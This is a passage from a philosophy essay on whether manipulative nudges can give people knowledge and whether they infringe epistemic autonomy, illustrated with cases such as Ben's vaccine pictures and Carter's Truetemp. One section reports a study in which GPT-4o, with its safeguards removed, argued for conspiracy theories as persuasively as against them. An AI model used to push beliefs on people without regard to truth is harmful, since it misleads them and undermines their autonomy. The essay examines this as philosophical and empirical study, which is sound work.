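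Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock (2021), replying to Grundmann, raise the generality problem. Every event belongs to many types of process, and some types lead to the truth more often than others. Suppose Alicia is never wrong when she publicises a verdict but is wrong 40% of the time when she campaigns for a politician. Mia's method could easily have misled her if we describe it as being steered by Alicia, but not if we describe it as being steered by Alicia about a verdict. The story gives us no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

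The problem arises for any theory that ties knowledge to the reliability of a process. Grundmann doesn't try to solve it, and refers his critics to several solutions others have proposed. But he needs a solution that describes the process narrowly enough to leave out the other people who could have shown Mia ugly photographs. The description also can't be so narrow that it covers only this one success, because then any lucky guess would count as safe.

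Matheson and Joly Chock also doubt that Alicia's campaign would work on most people. They cite evidence that shocking pictures of the Covid-19 pandemic, such as hospital workers lifting body bags into a refrigerated lorry, did little to change the minds of people who doubted the danger, and even strengthened some people's doubts. Suppose Mia is the only member Alicia persuades. The nudging is then no longer effective on Grundmann's conditions, so Mia doesn't know that John is guilty, even though nothing about her has changed. Matheson and Joly Chock think it unfair that she should lose her knowledge because other people are stubborn.

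Grundmann answers that other people can make a difference to whether someone has knowledge. If someone happens to look at a stopped clock only at the two moments each day when it is right, the false beliefs of everyone else who looks at it help to explain why she doesn't know the time. Alternatively, he says, we could judge the method separately for each person, since people have different biases. This second answer protects Mia's claim to knowledge, but it describes her method even more narrowly and so makes the generality problem harder. He could also have pointed out that most of the stubborn members keep a false belief they already had, which Alicia's method fails to correct but doesn't produce. Only the members whom the photographs lead further into error would count against the method's safety.

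A different worry is that, on Grundmann's account, Mia's evidence makes no difference to whether she knows. If Alicia is reliable enough, she could give knowledge to someone who had never heard of the trial and had no reason to think John guilty. Matheson and Joly Chock compare this person to the philosopher Laurence BonJour's character Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no idea that he has it. One day it makes him believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. From Norman's point of view he is right by accident, and most philosophers deny that his belief is justified.

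Grundmann replies that people have some knowledge without evidence. For instance, they can usually tell what they are thinking without inferring it from anything. Norman's belief is unjustified because it looks to him like a mere hunch, which gives him a reason to distrust it (a defeater).

The reply works for Norman, but it has an awkward consequence for manipulation. If Grundmann is right, a manipulator who hides what he is doing is more likely to give people knowledge than one who hides it badly. A clumsy nudge might leave someone wondering why she suddenly felt sure that John was a murderer, and then she would have a defeater too, whereas a skilful nudge would make the belief feel so natural that she never wondered.

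### What Mia's belief rests on

Matheson and Joly Chock don't deny that Mia knows, but they think evidentialists can explain her knowledge better than Grundmann can, because the photographs may have led her to base her belief on the evidence after all. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, and philosophers disagree about what that relation consists in.

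On a doxastic account, people base a belief on certain reasons if they take those reasons to support it, whatever caused the belief. Once the photographs have turned Mia against John, she might look back at the trial and decide that the evidence was strong, and her belief would then be based on that evidence. On a causal account, the evidence has to help produce the belief, but it need not be the only cause. People rarely believe anything from pure motives, so if it had to be the only cause, we would know almost nothing. Perhaps the evidence had nearly convinced Mia, and the photographs only removed her remaining doubts.

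Grundmann rejects the doxastic account. Someone may consider two reasons good but believe something because of only one of them, so approving of a reason can't be the same as believing for that reason. He finds the causal account more interesting and accepts that a nudge could sometimes make a person responsive to her evidence. But he says this isn't what happens to Mia, because her evidence played no part in changing her mind and the photographs would have convinced her without it.

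Piedrahita and Vermaire test both approaches with an example in which a prosecutor appeals to a juror's racism, and the juror concludes that the defendant is guilty. He is guilty, and the evidence against him is strong. Her prejudice also makes her think that the evidence supports the verdict. We can suppose too that prosecutors in this example make racist appeals only against guilty people. The juror then meets the doxastic account's basing requirement, and a safety theorist who counts the prosecutors as part of the juror's method should say that her belief is safe. Piedrahita and Vermaire think she clearly doesn't know that the defendant is guilty.

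The example has the same structure as Political Loyalty. If it seems more obvious that the juror lacks knowledge, this may be partly because racism is repugnant. We should be careful about letting moral disgust decide a question about knowledge. Still, it is hard to find a difference between the cases that would give Mia knowledge but deny it to the juror.

Piedrahita and Vermaire agree that a belief can be knowledge even if irrationality played a small part in it. Suppose a man who blames thieves whenever he loses something watches security footage of a pickpocket taking his wallet. He knows that somebody stole it, because the footage would have convinced him anyway. But Piedrahita and Vermaire don't accept that a person has knowledge if he would have remained undecided without the irrational influence.

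Lukas Schwengerer, in *Partially Autonomous Belief*, gives two examples that separate these possibilities. He begins with experiments on how easily people process information. In one, people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Lima is in Peru" true when they read it in a colour that stood out from the background. In another, people who hadn't been warned about the effect found "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", apparently because it rhymes. Such effects seldom produce a belief by themselves, since people also think about what they are reading.

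Schwengerer then imagines Tom, who wants to know why jobs are scarce in his country. Some politicians blame an intricate conspiracy, while others blame a recession and keep repeating the rhyming slogan "Recession in session". Tom considers the arguments and they don't quite convince him, but the simple explanation feels so right that he accepts it. Ella, an economist, hears the same slogan and also finds it appealing, but the arguments would have convinced her without it. If the recession really is to blame, Schwengerer says, Ella knows this and Tom does not, because Tom's reasoning contributed to his belief but didn't settle it.

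### Nudges that let the evidence work

Enabling nudges can lead to knowledge without any of Grundmann's assumptions. Piedrahita and Vermaire describe two nudgers, Ada and Zuzu. You have good evidence for something and would normally believe it, but Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that is about to stop you from doing so. Zuzu removes the distraction in time, and you form the belief on your evidence, as you would have if Ada had left you alone.

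Zuzu has nudged you, because she made you more likely to form the belief without giving you new reasons. You were lucky that she came along, but this luck doesn't undermine your knowledge, just as it doesn't when someone can do her maths homework because she narrowly escaped being starved of oxygen. Evidentialists and virtue theorists can agree that you know, because your own reasoning produced the belief from good evidence.

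Alicia could have tried something similar by giving the party members a summary of the evidence with John's name taken out, asking them whether the unnamed defendant was guilty, and only then telling them who he was. Some would no doubt have changed their minds again on hearing the name. Any who didn't would have believed in his guilt because of the evidence.

John's ugliness in Alicia's photographs did more than cancel the charm that was distorting Mia's judgement. Without any evidence, Mia would still have thought him guilty because of the photographs, whereas a person with no evidence stays undecided if Zuzu only removes a distraction. Comparing what the evidence and the irrelevant influence could each have done alone also sorts out the other cases.

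| Person | Would the evidence alone have been enough? | Would the irrelevant influence alone have been enough? | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man who sees the pickpocket on film | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The person whom Zuzu helps | Yes, without the distraction | No | Yes |
| Tom, who likes the slogan | No | No | Disputed |
| Mia, who sees the photographs | No | Yes | Only on a theory like Grundmann's |

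Tom is the hard case. On Matheson and Joly Chock's causal account, he may have knowledge. Schwengerer denies that he does, and Piedrahita and Vermaire's view of the last push also gives a reason to think he doesn't.

Dana is more like Mia than like Tom. Before Ben used the pictures, she thought the vaccine was dangerous, and she may never have seen the trial data. If she has no evidence that the vaccine is safe, Ben's pictures can't help her respond to that evidence. An enabling nudge therefore works only for someone who already has the evidence, like Dana in the version of the case where she was reading the trial data while the television showed frightening needles.

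Enabling nudges can still be objectionable. Piedrahita and Vermaire mention that managing someone's distractions for her may be patronising and may deprive her of the chance to learn to ignore them herself. They claim only that enabling nudges have an advantage over nudges that exploit people's irrationality.

### Does knowledge have to be autonomous?

Most of the theories so far require a belief to have the right connection to evidence or truth. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, J. Adam Carter (2020) argues that knowledge also requires the person to have acquired the belief autonomously, a view he went on to defend in his book *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022).

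Carter starts from Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has put a thermometer in Truetemp's head, connected to a device that makes him believe whatever temperature it measures. He has no idea it is there. The device makes him think, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Almost everyone agrees that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although the device is very accurate.

One explanation is that Truetemp has no reason for his belief. So Carter imagines a more advanced device that also makes Truetemp believe a good reason and base his temperature belief on it. Truetemp still doesn't seem to know. Another explanation is that the belief doesn't come from an ability of his own, one that works together with the rest of his mind. So Carter imagines a device that rewires Truetemp's mind until the device's readings fit in with his other ways of forming beliefs. He still doesn't seem to know.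 Carter concludes that no requirement about reasons, reliability or ability will explain the failure, because a sufficiently advanced device could always make his belief meet it. Truetemp doesn't know because the surgeon's device has compelled him to believe.

On Carter's final definition, a belief is autonomous unless two things are true of it:

1. The person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive competences, or that got in before she had any.
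2. As a result, she can't easily give it up.

Competence here requires suitable conditions as well as skill. Schwengerer reports Carter's example of Julian, who wants scientists to implant facts about aeronautics in his brain. They let him check each fact first and reject any he doubts, but he is drunk and accepts them all. Julian has used his mind, but not competently. The same is true if he is sober but has no time or books to check anything. Manipulators could also bypass people's competence by hurrying them, even if those people are thinking as hard as they can.

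Carter's definition doesn't rule out route C just because the pictures seem to bypass Dana's competence. A belief fails Carter's test only if it meets both conditions, and a doxastic nudge by definition leaves the person able to revise her belief. If Dana could easily drop her new belief on meeting good evidence against it, the belief counts as autonomous. Beliefs produced by brainwashing or implants fail the test, but those produced by ordinary nudges pass. Mia's belief might still fail if the photographs made her so confident that no evidence could change her mind. For her belief to be knowledge, Dana would also need justification, and it is hard to see what hers would be.

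It is doubtful, however, whether Carter should keep the second condition. He supports it with a version of the case in which Truetemp can give up his belief but keeps it after examining it and learning that the device is reliable. This Truetemp may well know the temperature, but he now has evidence, which is different from being able to change his mind. Chris Tweedt, in a review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, adds that a device could rewire Truetemp's whole mind so that he gives up beliefs when he meets strong evidence against them. His beliefs would then pass Carter's test, yet Carter says that a person rewired like this isn't autonomous. Tweedt advises him to drop the second condition. Any belief that bypassed a person's competence would then fail the test, probably including Dana's.

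Tweedt also questions whether autonomy is a separate requirement for knowledge. It might be part of what makes a belief justified, or even part of what makes it the person's own. And if the device is well integrated, perhaps Truetemp does know, just as a person with an artificial heart still pumps blood. Kurt Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, argues that virtue theorists already have what Carter wants, since they say that a knower reaches the truth by exercising her competence. No device could compel her to do that, because a compelled belief wouldn't be an exercise of competence. This seems right, so virtue theorists can explain why Truetemp and Mia both lack knowledge without adding anything to their theory.

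Sylvan and Carter disagree more sharply about whether a belief's history matters. Carter imagines two women, Ann and Beth, who both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists brainwashed Beth until everything in her mind about Roman history matched Ann's. Carter says only Ann knows. Sylvan replies that if the two minds are the same, Beth now holds the belief as rationally as Ann does, and so she may know it too. He compares her to people who trust North Korean state television out of patriotism but can still learn about the local weather from it when the broadcasts are accurate.

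Sylvan's comparison has an uncomfortable consequence in Ben's case. On route D, Ben convinces Dana that she is too anxious to judge evidence, and she adopts his view of the vaccine. Ben knows the vaccine is safe, and people often gain knowledge by believing someone who knows. If manipulated trust can still lead to knowledge, Dana may well know the vaccine is safe. One could reply that she no longer trusts herself to tell whom to believe, and so can't take Ben's word competently. Even so, she has a better claim to knowledge on route D than on route C, although most people would think Ben treats her worse on route D.

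### Persuasion by machines

Tweedt points out that Carter's question could become practical if brain implants such as Elon Musk's Neuralink one day supply people with information. Machines that persuade by conversation already exist, and they raise the generality problem in a form researchers can study. In three experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was as effective at raising people's belief in the theories as at lowering it.

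Suppose one of these people correctly concluded that a conspiracy theory was false. If her method was talking to GPT-4o, it could easily have led her to a false belief, because a different instruction would probably have moved her towards believing the theory. Her method looks safer if we describe it as talking to a model told to argue against conspiracy theories, but that model would also argue against a true one. Her belief is therefore safe only if whoever wrote the instruction knew which theories were false. The conditions Grundmann places on Alicia then apply to the person instructing the model.

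An evidentialist would look at what the conversation contained. If the model gave her accurate evidence that the theory was false, and she changed her mind because of it, she may know it is false, whatever the model might have told her under other instructions. But if she would have found invented evidence just as convincing, a virtue theorist could doubt that she reached the truth by competence. The experiments support that doubt to some extent, since the participants on average moved about as far in either direction. They don't tell us how any one person reached her conclusion. (How reliable assistants are in ordinary use is a further matter.)

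*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes designing AI systems that ask questions and help people inquire instead of nudging them towards a predetermined choice. Such a system could work like an enabling nudge. If it asked Dana what would change her mind about the vaccine, she might remember the trial data and start to weigh them. But a question can also steer her. Asking whether she has noticed how unpleasant the vaccine's opponents look would work the same way as route C.

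### What is left to explain

Suppose Grundmann is right and Ben meets his conditions. Ben knows the vaccine is safe, he wants Dana to believe the truth, and his pictures work reliably. Dana then knows that the vaccine is safe, so if Ben has wronged her as a knower, the wrong can't be that he left her without knowledge.

Safety theorists can say that a careless or dishonest nudger's victims lack knowledge even when he happens to steer them to the truth, because he might have misled them. Grundmann's conditions rule out this possibility for Ben, so his critics have to find something wrong with the way he gave Dana her knowledge. One possible answer is that being a knower involves more than having knowledge. If knowers are people who give and ask for reasons, Ben has kept Dana out of that exchange. She may know that the vaccine is safe and still be unable to give a sensible answer when a friend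 asks her why.

Suppose that route C can't give Dana knowledge, as evidentialists and virtue theorists think. This helps explain how she could have a complaint even though her belief is true, because Ben could have offered her the trial data and a chance to know. But he hasn't taken away any knowledge of the vaccine's safety, since she used to think it was dangerous. People also often fail to give each other knowledge without wronging anyone. If Ben had mentioned that the vaccine was safe and Dana had believed him only because she liked his voice, she wouldn't have known it, and he would have done nothing wrong. So we still need to know why Ben owed her a chance to know, or at least owed it to her not to use the pictures.

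A lack of knowledge also doesn't explain the wrong on the other routes. On route D, Dana may gain knowledge from Ben's word while he damages her confidence in her own judgement. On route B, she bases a true belief on three good reports. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence a person has never seen can prevent her from knowing, but Breakey's complaint about the hidden report doesn't depend on the answer.

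Consent also affects the two questions differently. Carter compares a driver who chose to take hallucinogenic drugs with one who was forced to take them. Only the first is responsible for the crash he causes. But Carter says that if Truetemp had paid the surgeon to implant the device, this would not by itself bring him any closer to knowing the temperature. The same should be true of Dana. If she had asked Ben to use whatever pictures would get her over her fear of the vaccine, she would have much less to complain about, but she would know no more about whether it was safe.

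## Deciding whether a person's epistemic autonomy was infringed

Since a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain how Ben wrongs Dana, her complaint might be that he interfered with her epistemic autonomy. Breakey appealed to this autonomy to argue against hiding the report, and Carter made it a condition of knowledge. But it isn't obvious what governing one's own beliefs could mean, since people learn nearly everything they know from others.

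### What governing one's own beliefs involves

Immanuel Kant urged people to use their own reason. On the strictest reading, this means thinking everything out for oneself and never believing something because another person says so, which nobody could do. Dana can't run a vaccine trial, and when Ben explains the data to her, as in route A, she still takes the researchers' word that the volunteers existed and that somebody counted them correctly. Route A would therefore fail the strict standard along with the other routes. Letting her trust people whose reliability she has checked herself doesn't help much, because to check a stranger's record she has to trust whoever kept it.

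*Why Think for Yourself* describes a narrower kind of autonomy, "autonomy in deliberation", which people show when they work through information themselves rather than merely defer. The distinction is real, but this kind of autonomy is a poor standard for judging what others do to us. For example, a stranger who tells Dana the time gives her nothing to deliberate about but doesn't wrong her.

A second conception is that people govern their own beliefs when they trust others for good reasons. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, takes the virtue of intellectual autonomy to involve relying on others and outsourcing some of one's thinking. Levy, in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, would rather drop the term "intellectual autonomy", which he thinks is misleading at best, because thinking well about what other people tell us means thinking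 with them and responding intelligently to their testimony. On this conception, people govern their own beliefs when they study trial data or sensibly trust a good doctor, but not when they go by ugly photographs.

Daniel Bracker and René van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject both extreme and weak forms of "epistemic egoism", the ideal of relying on oneself. They suggest that epistemic autonomy has four typical features, each of which comes in degrees:

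- figuring things out for oneself
- trusting others with good reason
- forming beliefs without bypassing one's cognitive competences
- believing conscientiously

In one example, nine-year-old Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses Grammarly, a program that corrects people's writing. If Agnes is instead a professional editor, she keeps a high degree of autonomy when using it, presumably because she can tell a good correction from a bad one.

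The example also shows that a person can have low autonomy without anyone having infringed it, as the nine-year-old does because of age. To decide whether Ben infringed Dana's autonomy, we compare how she governs her belief now with how she would have governed it if he had left her alone or told her what he knew. If her fear of the vaccine came from a rumour, she wasn't governing that belief well before he intervened, and on route C he has only replaced one badly governed belief with another. His best defence is that he left her no worse off, although he could have taken route A instead.

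Relational accounts treat other people as part of what makes self-government possible. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, which Levy leads, describes autonomy as "scaffolded" and studies when the scaffolding stops supporting people and becomes paternalistic. On this view, Ben infringed Dana's epistemic autonomy only if his influence left her less able to govern her own beliefs than some other influence would have.

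### A trusting patient and a frightened one

Rebecca Brown argues in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* that depending on experts is not in itself a problem for autonomy. In a shorter piece, *Expertise and Autonomy in Medical Decision Making*, she imagines a patient with severe headaches, dizziness and a nasty cough. The doctor diagnoses "maladitis" and says a week of a drug called anti-mal should clear it up. Without the drug, the symptoms should still go away, but only after some weeks.

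Suppose that two patients, Rosa and Victor, have maladitis and that anti-mal is the best treatment for both. Rosa believes her doctor because doctors train for years and this one has treated her family well. Victor is sceptical, so his doctor describes at length a man who choked to death from a complication of maladitis, and doesn't mention that this happens to one patient in a million. Victor is terrified and becomes convinced that he needs the drug. (If he had merely given in and swallowed it, the doctor would have manipulated his choice but not his belief.)

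Both patients now believe a true diagnosis that they couldn't have worked out and can't check. But if Rosa learned that her doctor had bought her diploma, or earned a commission on every packet of anti-mal, she would think again. She made a reasonable judgement about whom to trust. Victor made no such judgement, and the story would have scared him just as much if a quack had told it to sell a useless drug.

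Fear is not wrong in itself. If the complication killed one in ten untreated patients, a doctor who said so plainly would frighten Victor, and should. That fear would be a response to the high risk, but in our case his fear makes him think the risk is high.

Grundmann might point out that Victor's doctor tells the story only when the drug is needed, so Victor's belief is as safe as Rosa's. Even if that is right, only the doctor's judgement keeps Victor's belief true. Rosa's belief depends on her doctor's judgement too, but also on her own judgement that the doctor is worth listening to.

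But Rosa can defer too far. Brown herself thinks that doctors' expertise is likely to fall short in several ways, and the University of Oxford project notes that deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values. The doctor knows how long maladitis lasts, but not whether Rosa would rather cough for three weeks than feel sick for one. If Rosa treats "you should take the drug" as a purely medical fact, she gives away a part of the decision on which the doctor has no special knowledge. Rosa then loses some autonomy, though the doctor may have done nothing to infringe it.

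### Why nudging upsets autonomy

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), David Enoch tries to explain what is missing when someone gets what she wanted with somebody else's help. The best nudges don't deceive or force anyone, and they leave every option open, yet they still seem to fail to fully respect people's autonomy. Enoch distinguishes two values called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. A man on a diet who gives in to a dessert is sovereign but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away despite his protests, he keeps to the diet but no longer has the final say.

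In Enoch's main example, a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. To help him, the owner of the cafeteria where he eats lunch puts the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take any. He could have reached for it with no extra effort, so the choice was his, and he kept to his commitments. To explain what went wrong, Enoch borrows the virtue theorists' example of an archer.

| | Success | The person's own part | How the two must connect |
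|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | The arrow hits the target | She shoots skilfully | It hits because she shot skilfully |
| Knowledge | The belief is true | She thinks competently | It is true because she thought competently |
| Autonomy | The choice fits her commitments | She has the final say | It fits because she had the final say |

The diner fails the test in the last column. His choice fits his commitments, but largely because of where the owner put the bacon. The owner planned this match, but it is accidental with respect to the diner's own self-control.

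Enoch uses "because" to mean that one thing explains another, not just that it is one of the countless causes every choice has. The man's parents meeting 55 years ago is a cause of his not taking the bacon, but it wouldn't answer someone who asked why he didn't take it. What counts as a good explanation depends on context. We normally explain a fire by the match and take the oxygen for granted. A nudge undermines autonomy to the extent that a good explanation of the choice has to mention it, so the loss is a matter of degree. A default that almost everyone sticks to undermines autonomy more than one with a slight effect. Intention also matters, because if the owner had put the bacon there for no particular reason, its position usually wouldn't be worth mentioning.

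Enoch thinks an effective nudge nearly always reduces autonomy somewhat, even when the nudger posts a sign disclosing it or people nudge themselves. But the nudge is pro tanto wrong only where the nudger owes it to the person not to upset her autonomy in that way.

### Applying the account to true beliefs

Enoch is writing about choices, but he suggests, very tentatively, that the link with knowledge may be more than an analogy. He quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who says that we want more than truth that comes to us by chance or from "some alien agency".

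Suppose Dana wants to believe the truth about vaccines, has the final say over what she believes, and remains free to change her mind. After route C, she has the true belief she wanted. But she came to be right because Ben knew the truth and picked pictures that would lead her to believe it. If he had been mistaken, she would have thought in just the same way and been wrong. On route A, a good explanation of why she is right is that she looked at the trial data.

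One could object that Ben is also part of the explanation in route A, since she would never have seen the data without him. Enoch considers a similar case, in which someone tells the man who keeps kosher that a dish contains bacon. He replies that the information helps explain the man's choice but the way he was told doesn't, and that information contributes to a person's reasoning while a nudge arguably bypasses it. He concedes that the second point adds a condition to his account.

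For beliefs this is a large concession, because other people are part of the explanation of most of what anyone believes. Rosa believes that anti-mal works because her doctor told her so. The doctor avoids infringing her autonomy only because the explanation also includes Rosa's own judgement of whom to trust. Enoch's account therefore can't replace the question of whether reasons changed someone's mind. It does help explain why the answer should matter to a person who wanted the truth and got it, but not through anything she did well.

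On route B, Dana's reasoning explains why she believes the vaccine is safe, but not why she has so few doubts, which is Ben's doing. In a 2023 draft called *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, Enoch describes a man who is far too impressed by television personalities with deep voices. To keep him from being misled about a judicial reform, a friend makes sure he is busy elsewhere when the most charismatic of them, a government supporter, is on air. Enoch thinks this offends against the man's autonomy even though it protects him from a mistake. He suggests that hiding evidence may be like restricting someone's options, which would make it an offence against sovereignty. If so, Ben's fault on route B differs from his fault on route C, where Dana keeps her sovereignty but it doesn't explain her success.

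On route D, Dana defers to Ben much as Rosa defers to her doctor. But Ben got Dana to defer by attacking her confidence in her own judgement, without giving her any better reason to trust his.

### What a true belief may lack

Besides missing out on the credit for being right, Dana may lack an understanding of why the vaccine is safe, which would be more useful to her. Understanding something means grasping how the facts about it are connected, so that one can see what would change if some of them were different. Suppose her pregnant sister asks whether the vaccine is safe for her too. If Dana had studied the trials, she might know whether any of the volunteers were pregnant, and she would realise that if none were, the results leave the question open. After route C, she can only repeat that the vaccine is safe.

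Dana also can't defend the belief if a colleague objects that the trials were too short to reveal slow side effects. An opponent of the vaccine with good manners and a pleasant face could win her back. She might also keep the belief when she shouldn't, by ignoring a genuine safety warning because she disliked the person who passed it on. Ideally a belief survives bad objections and gives way to good ones, but Dana can't tell them apart unless she knows what her belief is based on.

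Rosa has many of these gaps too, so they aren't enough to show that Ben infringed Dana's autonomy. Rosa doesn't understand how anti-mal works and would probably lose an argument with a clever sceptic. But she knows she is relying on her doctor. If someone challenges her, she can say so and go back and ask. Dana thinks she changed her mind by thinking it over, so it doesn't occur to her that anything is missing. Bracker and van Woudenberg use the term "autonomy self-deception" for cases where people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on a system. Dana has a similar illusion, but hers comes from Ben.

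### Handing one's beliefs to a system

People can also lose control of their beliefs without anyone intending it. Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses "epistemic agency" to mean people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people like her are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. He asks how AI could make it harder for her to give up the belief. A propagandist could use it to target her. Personalised feeds could keep opposing voices away from her. Or AI could make statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, so readily available that she never looks into the causes.

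Claire can still change her mind, just as the diner can still reach for the bacon, but it takes more effort than keeping her current belief. Of these influences, only the propaganda is clearly manipulation. The feed and the statistics might weaken her agency just as much even if nobody is trying to change her mind, so evidence that someone has lost control over her beliefs doesn't by itself show that anyone manipulated her.

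Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a loss of control that users may bring on themselves. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use their surroundings to save mental effort, for example by storing passwords on a computer. Belief offloading does the same for forming and maintaining beliefs. On their definition, it occurs if and only if an interaction meets three conditions:

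1. **Dependence.** The person adopts the belief because of the system's output, and the way the output frames, synthesises or recommends the claim is a non-trivial cause.
2. **Commitment or action.** She goes on to endorse the belief, reason from it or act on it.
3. **Sustained conformity.** Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the original output.

They also say that offloading comes in degrees and that a case may qualify before it meets the third condition, so that condition is better read as a sign that offloading has become settled than as a strict requirement.

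In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, which has a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a posh crowd, although Aldi would have suited the newcomer's own beliefs better. A user who instead asks about prices and quality and then decides for herself has offloaded only the search. Guingrich and colleagues similarly distinguish offloading a belief from delegating the research for it while keeping the final decision.

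The three conditions can show that a person depends on a source, but not whether that dependence is reasonable. Rosa would still meet all three if a doctor replaced the chatbot. What the doctor said leads her to believe that anti-mal works, she takes the drug, and she goes on believing it. Guingrich and colleagues try to separate offloading from ordinary testimony by saying that in offloading, the system generates or frames a claim the user wouldn't have produced alone, rather than merely passing on someone else's belief. But a doctor's diagnosis is also a claim that the patient couldn't have produced alone. Whether offloading reduces someone's autonomy must then depend on something else, such as whether she has good reason to trust the system on that kind of question and can tell when a question is beyond its abilities. Guingrich and colleagues also worry that people will end up unable to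 say in their own terms what they believe and why, but they leave the question of how often that happens to future research.

### Is epistemic autonomy worth protecting?

Enoch's draft contains a powerful argument that epistemic autonomy has little value. It can make sense for people to choose their own romantic partners even if their mothers would choose better, because it matters who makes the choice. Beliefs seem different. Suppose a woman thinks that a certain formula is a theorem, and a colleague whom she knows to be the better mathematician says it isn't. If she insists on thinking for herself, she has to believe something like "this is a theorem, but it probably isn't". She is like someone who judges a liquid's temperature with a finger and ignores an accurate thermometer. If only truth counts in belief, Dana seems to have no grounds for objecting when Ben supplies it.

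Enoch doesn't draw that conclusion. He argues that a person's autonomy can give other people a reason not to interfere even if it gives her no reason to believe one thing rather than another, and he thinks this is true of the television viewer. He also suggests that autonomy may be like sleep, which is valuable but hard to get by trying. People become autonomous in the course of pursuing the truth with their own resources. He finds it plausible that a life without any thinking for oneself would be poorer, even if relying on others made sense on many particular occasions.

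A simpler reply is also available. The woman should defer because she recognises that her colleague is more reliable, but Ben never gave Dana the chance to judge his reliability. He could have told her how he came to know about vaccines and let her decide whether to trust him. Enoch's argument supports deferring, as Rosa does, but not tricking people who haven't deferred. This reply is harder to accept if Dana would have refused to trust Ben for no good reason. The objection to route C would then have to be that even unreasonable people have a claim against being tricked in this way.

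Enoch doubts that the friend's offence against the television viewer is purely epistemic. She may just be infringing the viewer's autonomy in general, in a matter that happens to concern his beliefs. Enoch is willing to call the offence epistemic in a wider sense, because it bears on the viewer's capacity as a knower, and the central argument depends only on that wider sense.

A different objection is that parents, teachers, newspapers and chance meetings shape everyone's beliefs, so there is no state of mind free of influence for Ben to disturb. Sunstein often makes this point about choices, since any display of food has to put the bacon somewhere. Enoch agrees that no arrangement is neutral but doesn't think he needs one that is. He asks what explains the outcome, and a deliberate attempt to steer someone usually stands out in the explanation when background influences don't. Another reply,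 from relational accounts, is to judge each influence by whether it helps or hinders a person in managing her beliefs. The teacher who taught Dana to read a graph has probably shaped more of her beliefs than Ben ever will, but also left her better able to manage them.

Enoch's reply has a problem, because what stands out depends on what people take for granted. He admits that an explanation may not need to mention nudging where everyone assumes there is a lot of it. Autonomy would then appear to suffer least where manipulation is most common, for instance under constant propaganda, and that can't be right. He thinks it should be possible to count only the contexts relevant to the person and her autonomy, but he isn't sure how.

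Critics can also say that the complaint condemns harmless rhetoric, such as a lecturer's jokes or the attractive slides a head of department prepares when she wants something from the dean. Enoch imagines an employer who gives her staff all the reasons to save more for retirement, but in a deep voice, because she knows that people trust deep voices. The employees who save more do so partly because of the reasons and partly because of the voice. He accepts that the jokes, the slides and the voice each reduce autonomy a little, and concludes that people often act autonomously but rarely with full autonomy.

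Even this may concede too much. A joke that keeps students awake is like an enabling nudge, because it leaves them able to believe the lecture because of its arguments. The deep voice is more suspect if it makes the reasons seem better than they are. Still, most employees would probably laugh if they found out, while Victor would be furious to learn how rare the choking was. He was misled far more than they were, but a smaller exaggeration might also have angered him, since he had gone to his doctor for an honest account of the risks.

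## Deciding whether a duty to the person was broken

Victor seems to have a more serious grievance than the employees with the deep-voiced boss, because his doctor owed him an honest account. For Enoch, too, the wrongness of a nudge depends on what the nudger owed the person. So to find out whether Ben wrongs Dana, we need to know what he owes her.

### Bad thinking and broken duties

People can fall short as thinkers without wronging anybody. Suppose Dana's fear of the vaccine came from one alarming headline and she never read further. A friend could tell her that her belief was badly supported, but Dana wouldn't have broken a duty to the friend. Or suppose Ben took reasonable care but still misread a table in one of the trials, and passed the mistake on to Dana. He would have given her bad evidence, but she might have nothing to forgive.

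A directed duty is a duty to a particular person, and breaking it wrongs that person. If Ben promises to drive Dana to the clinic, he owes the lift to her. Other duties don't seem to be directed. It may be wrong to burn the last copy of a poem by someone who died centuries ago, but it is hard to name anyone this wrongs. A claim-right is the same relation as a directed duty, seen from the other person's side, so Dana has a claim-right that Ben do something if and only if he has a duty to her to do it. Dunne and Kotsonis take their account of wronging from philosophers such as Stephen Darwall, who hold that a claim-right also gives its holder the authority to demand what it protects.

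To find out who holds a claim, one can ask who may complain on her own behalf, who may forgive, and who could have waived the duty beforehand. If Ben forgets the lift he promised Dana, his neighbour may think badly of him, but only Dana can forgive him or could have told him not to bother. The test has exceptions, since babies have claims they can't waive, but it works well enough for two adults discussing a vaccine.

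Dana would have much less to complain about if she had asked Ben to use the ugly pictures. Her permission would make no difference if Ben's only fault on route C were using something that isn't evidence, so any duty he breaks there seems to be a duty to her. The same is true on route B, where Dana could have released Ben from the duty by asking for a short summary without the awkward findings. A bystander who knew about the fourth report could criticise Ben for hiding it but couldn't release him from the duty.

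This tells us whose claim it would be, but not whether she has one.

### What could give Dana a claim

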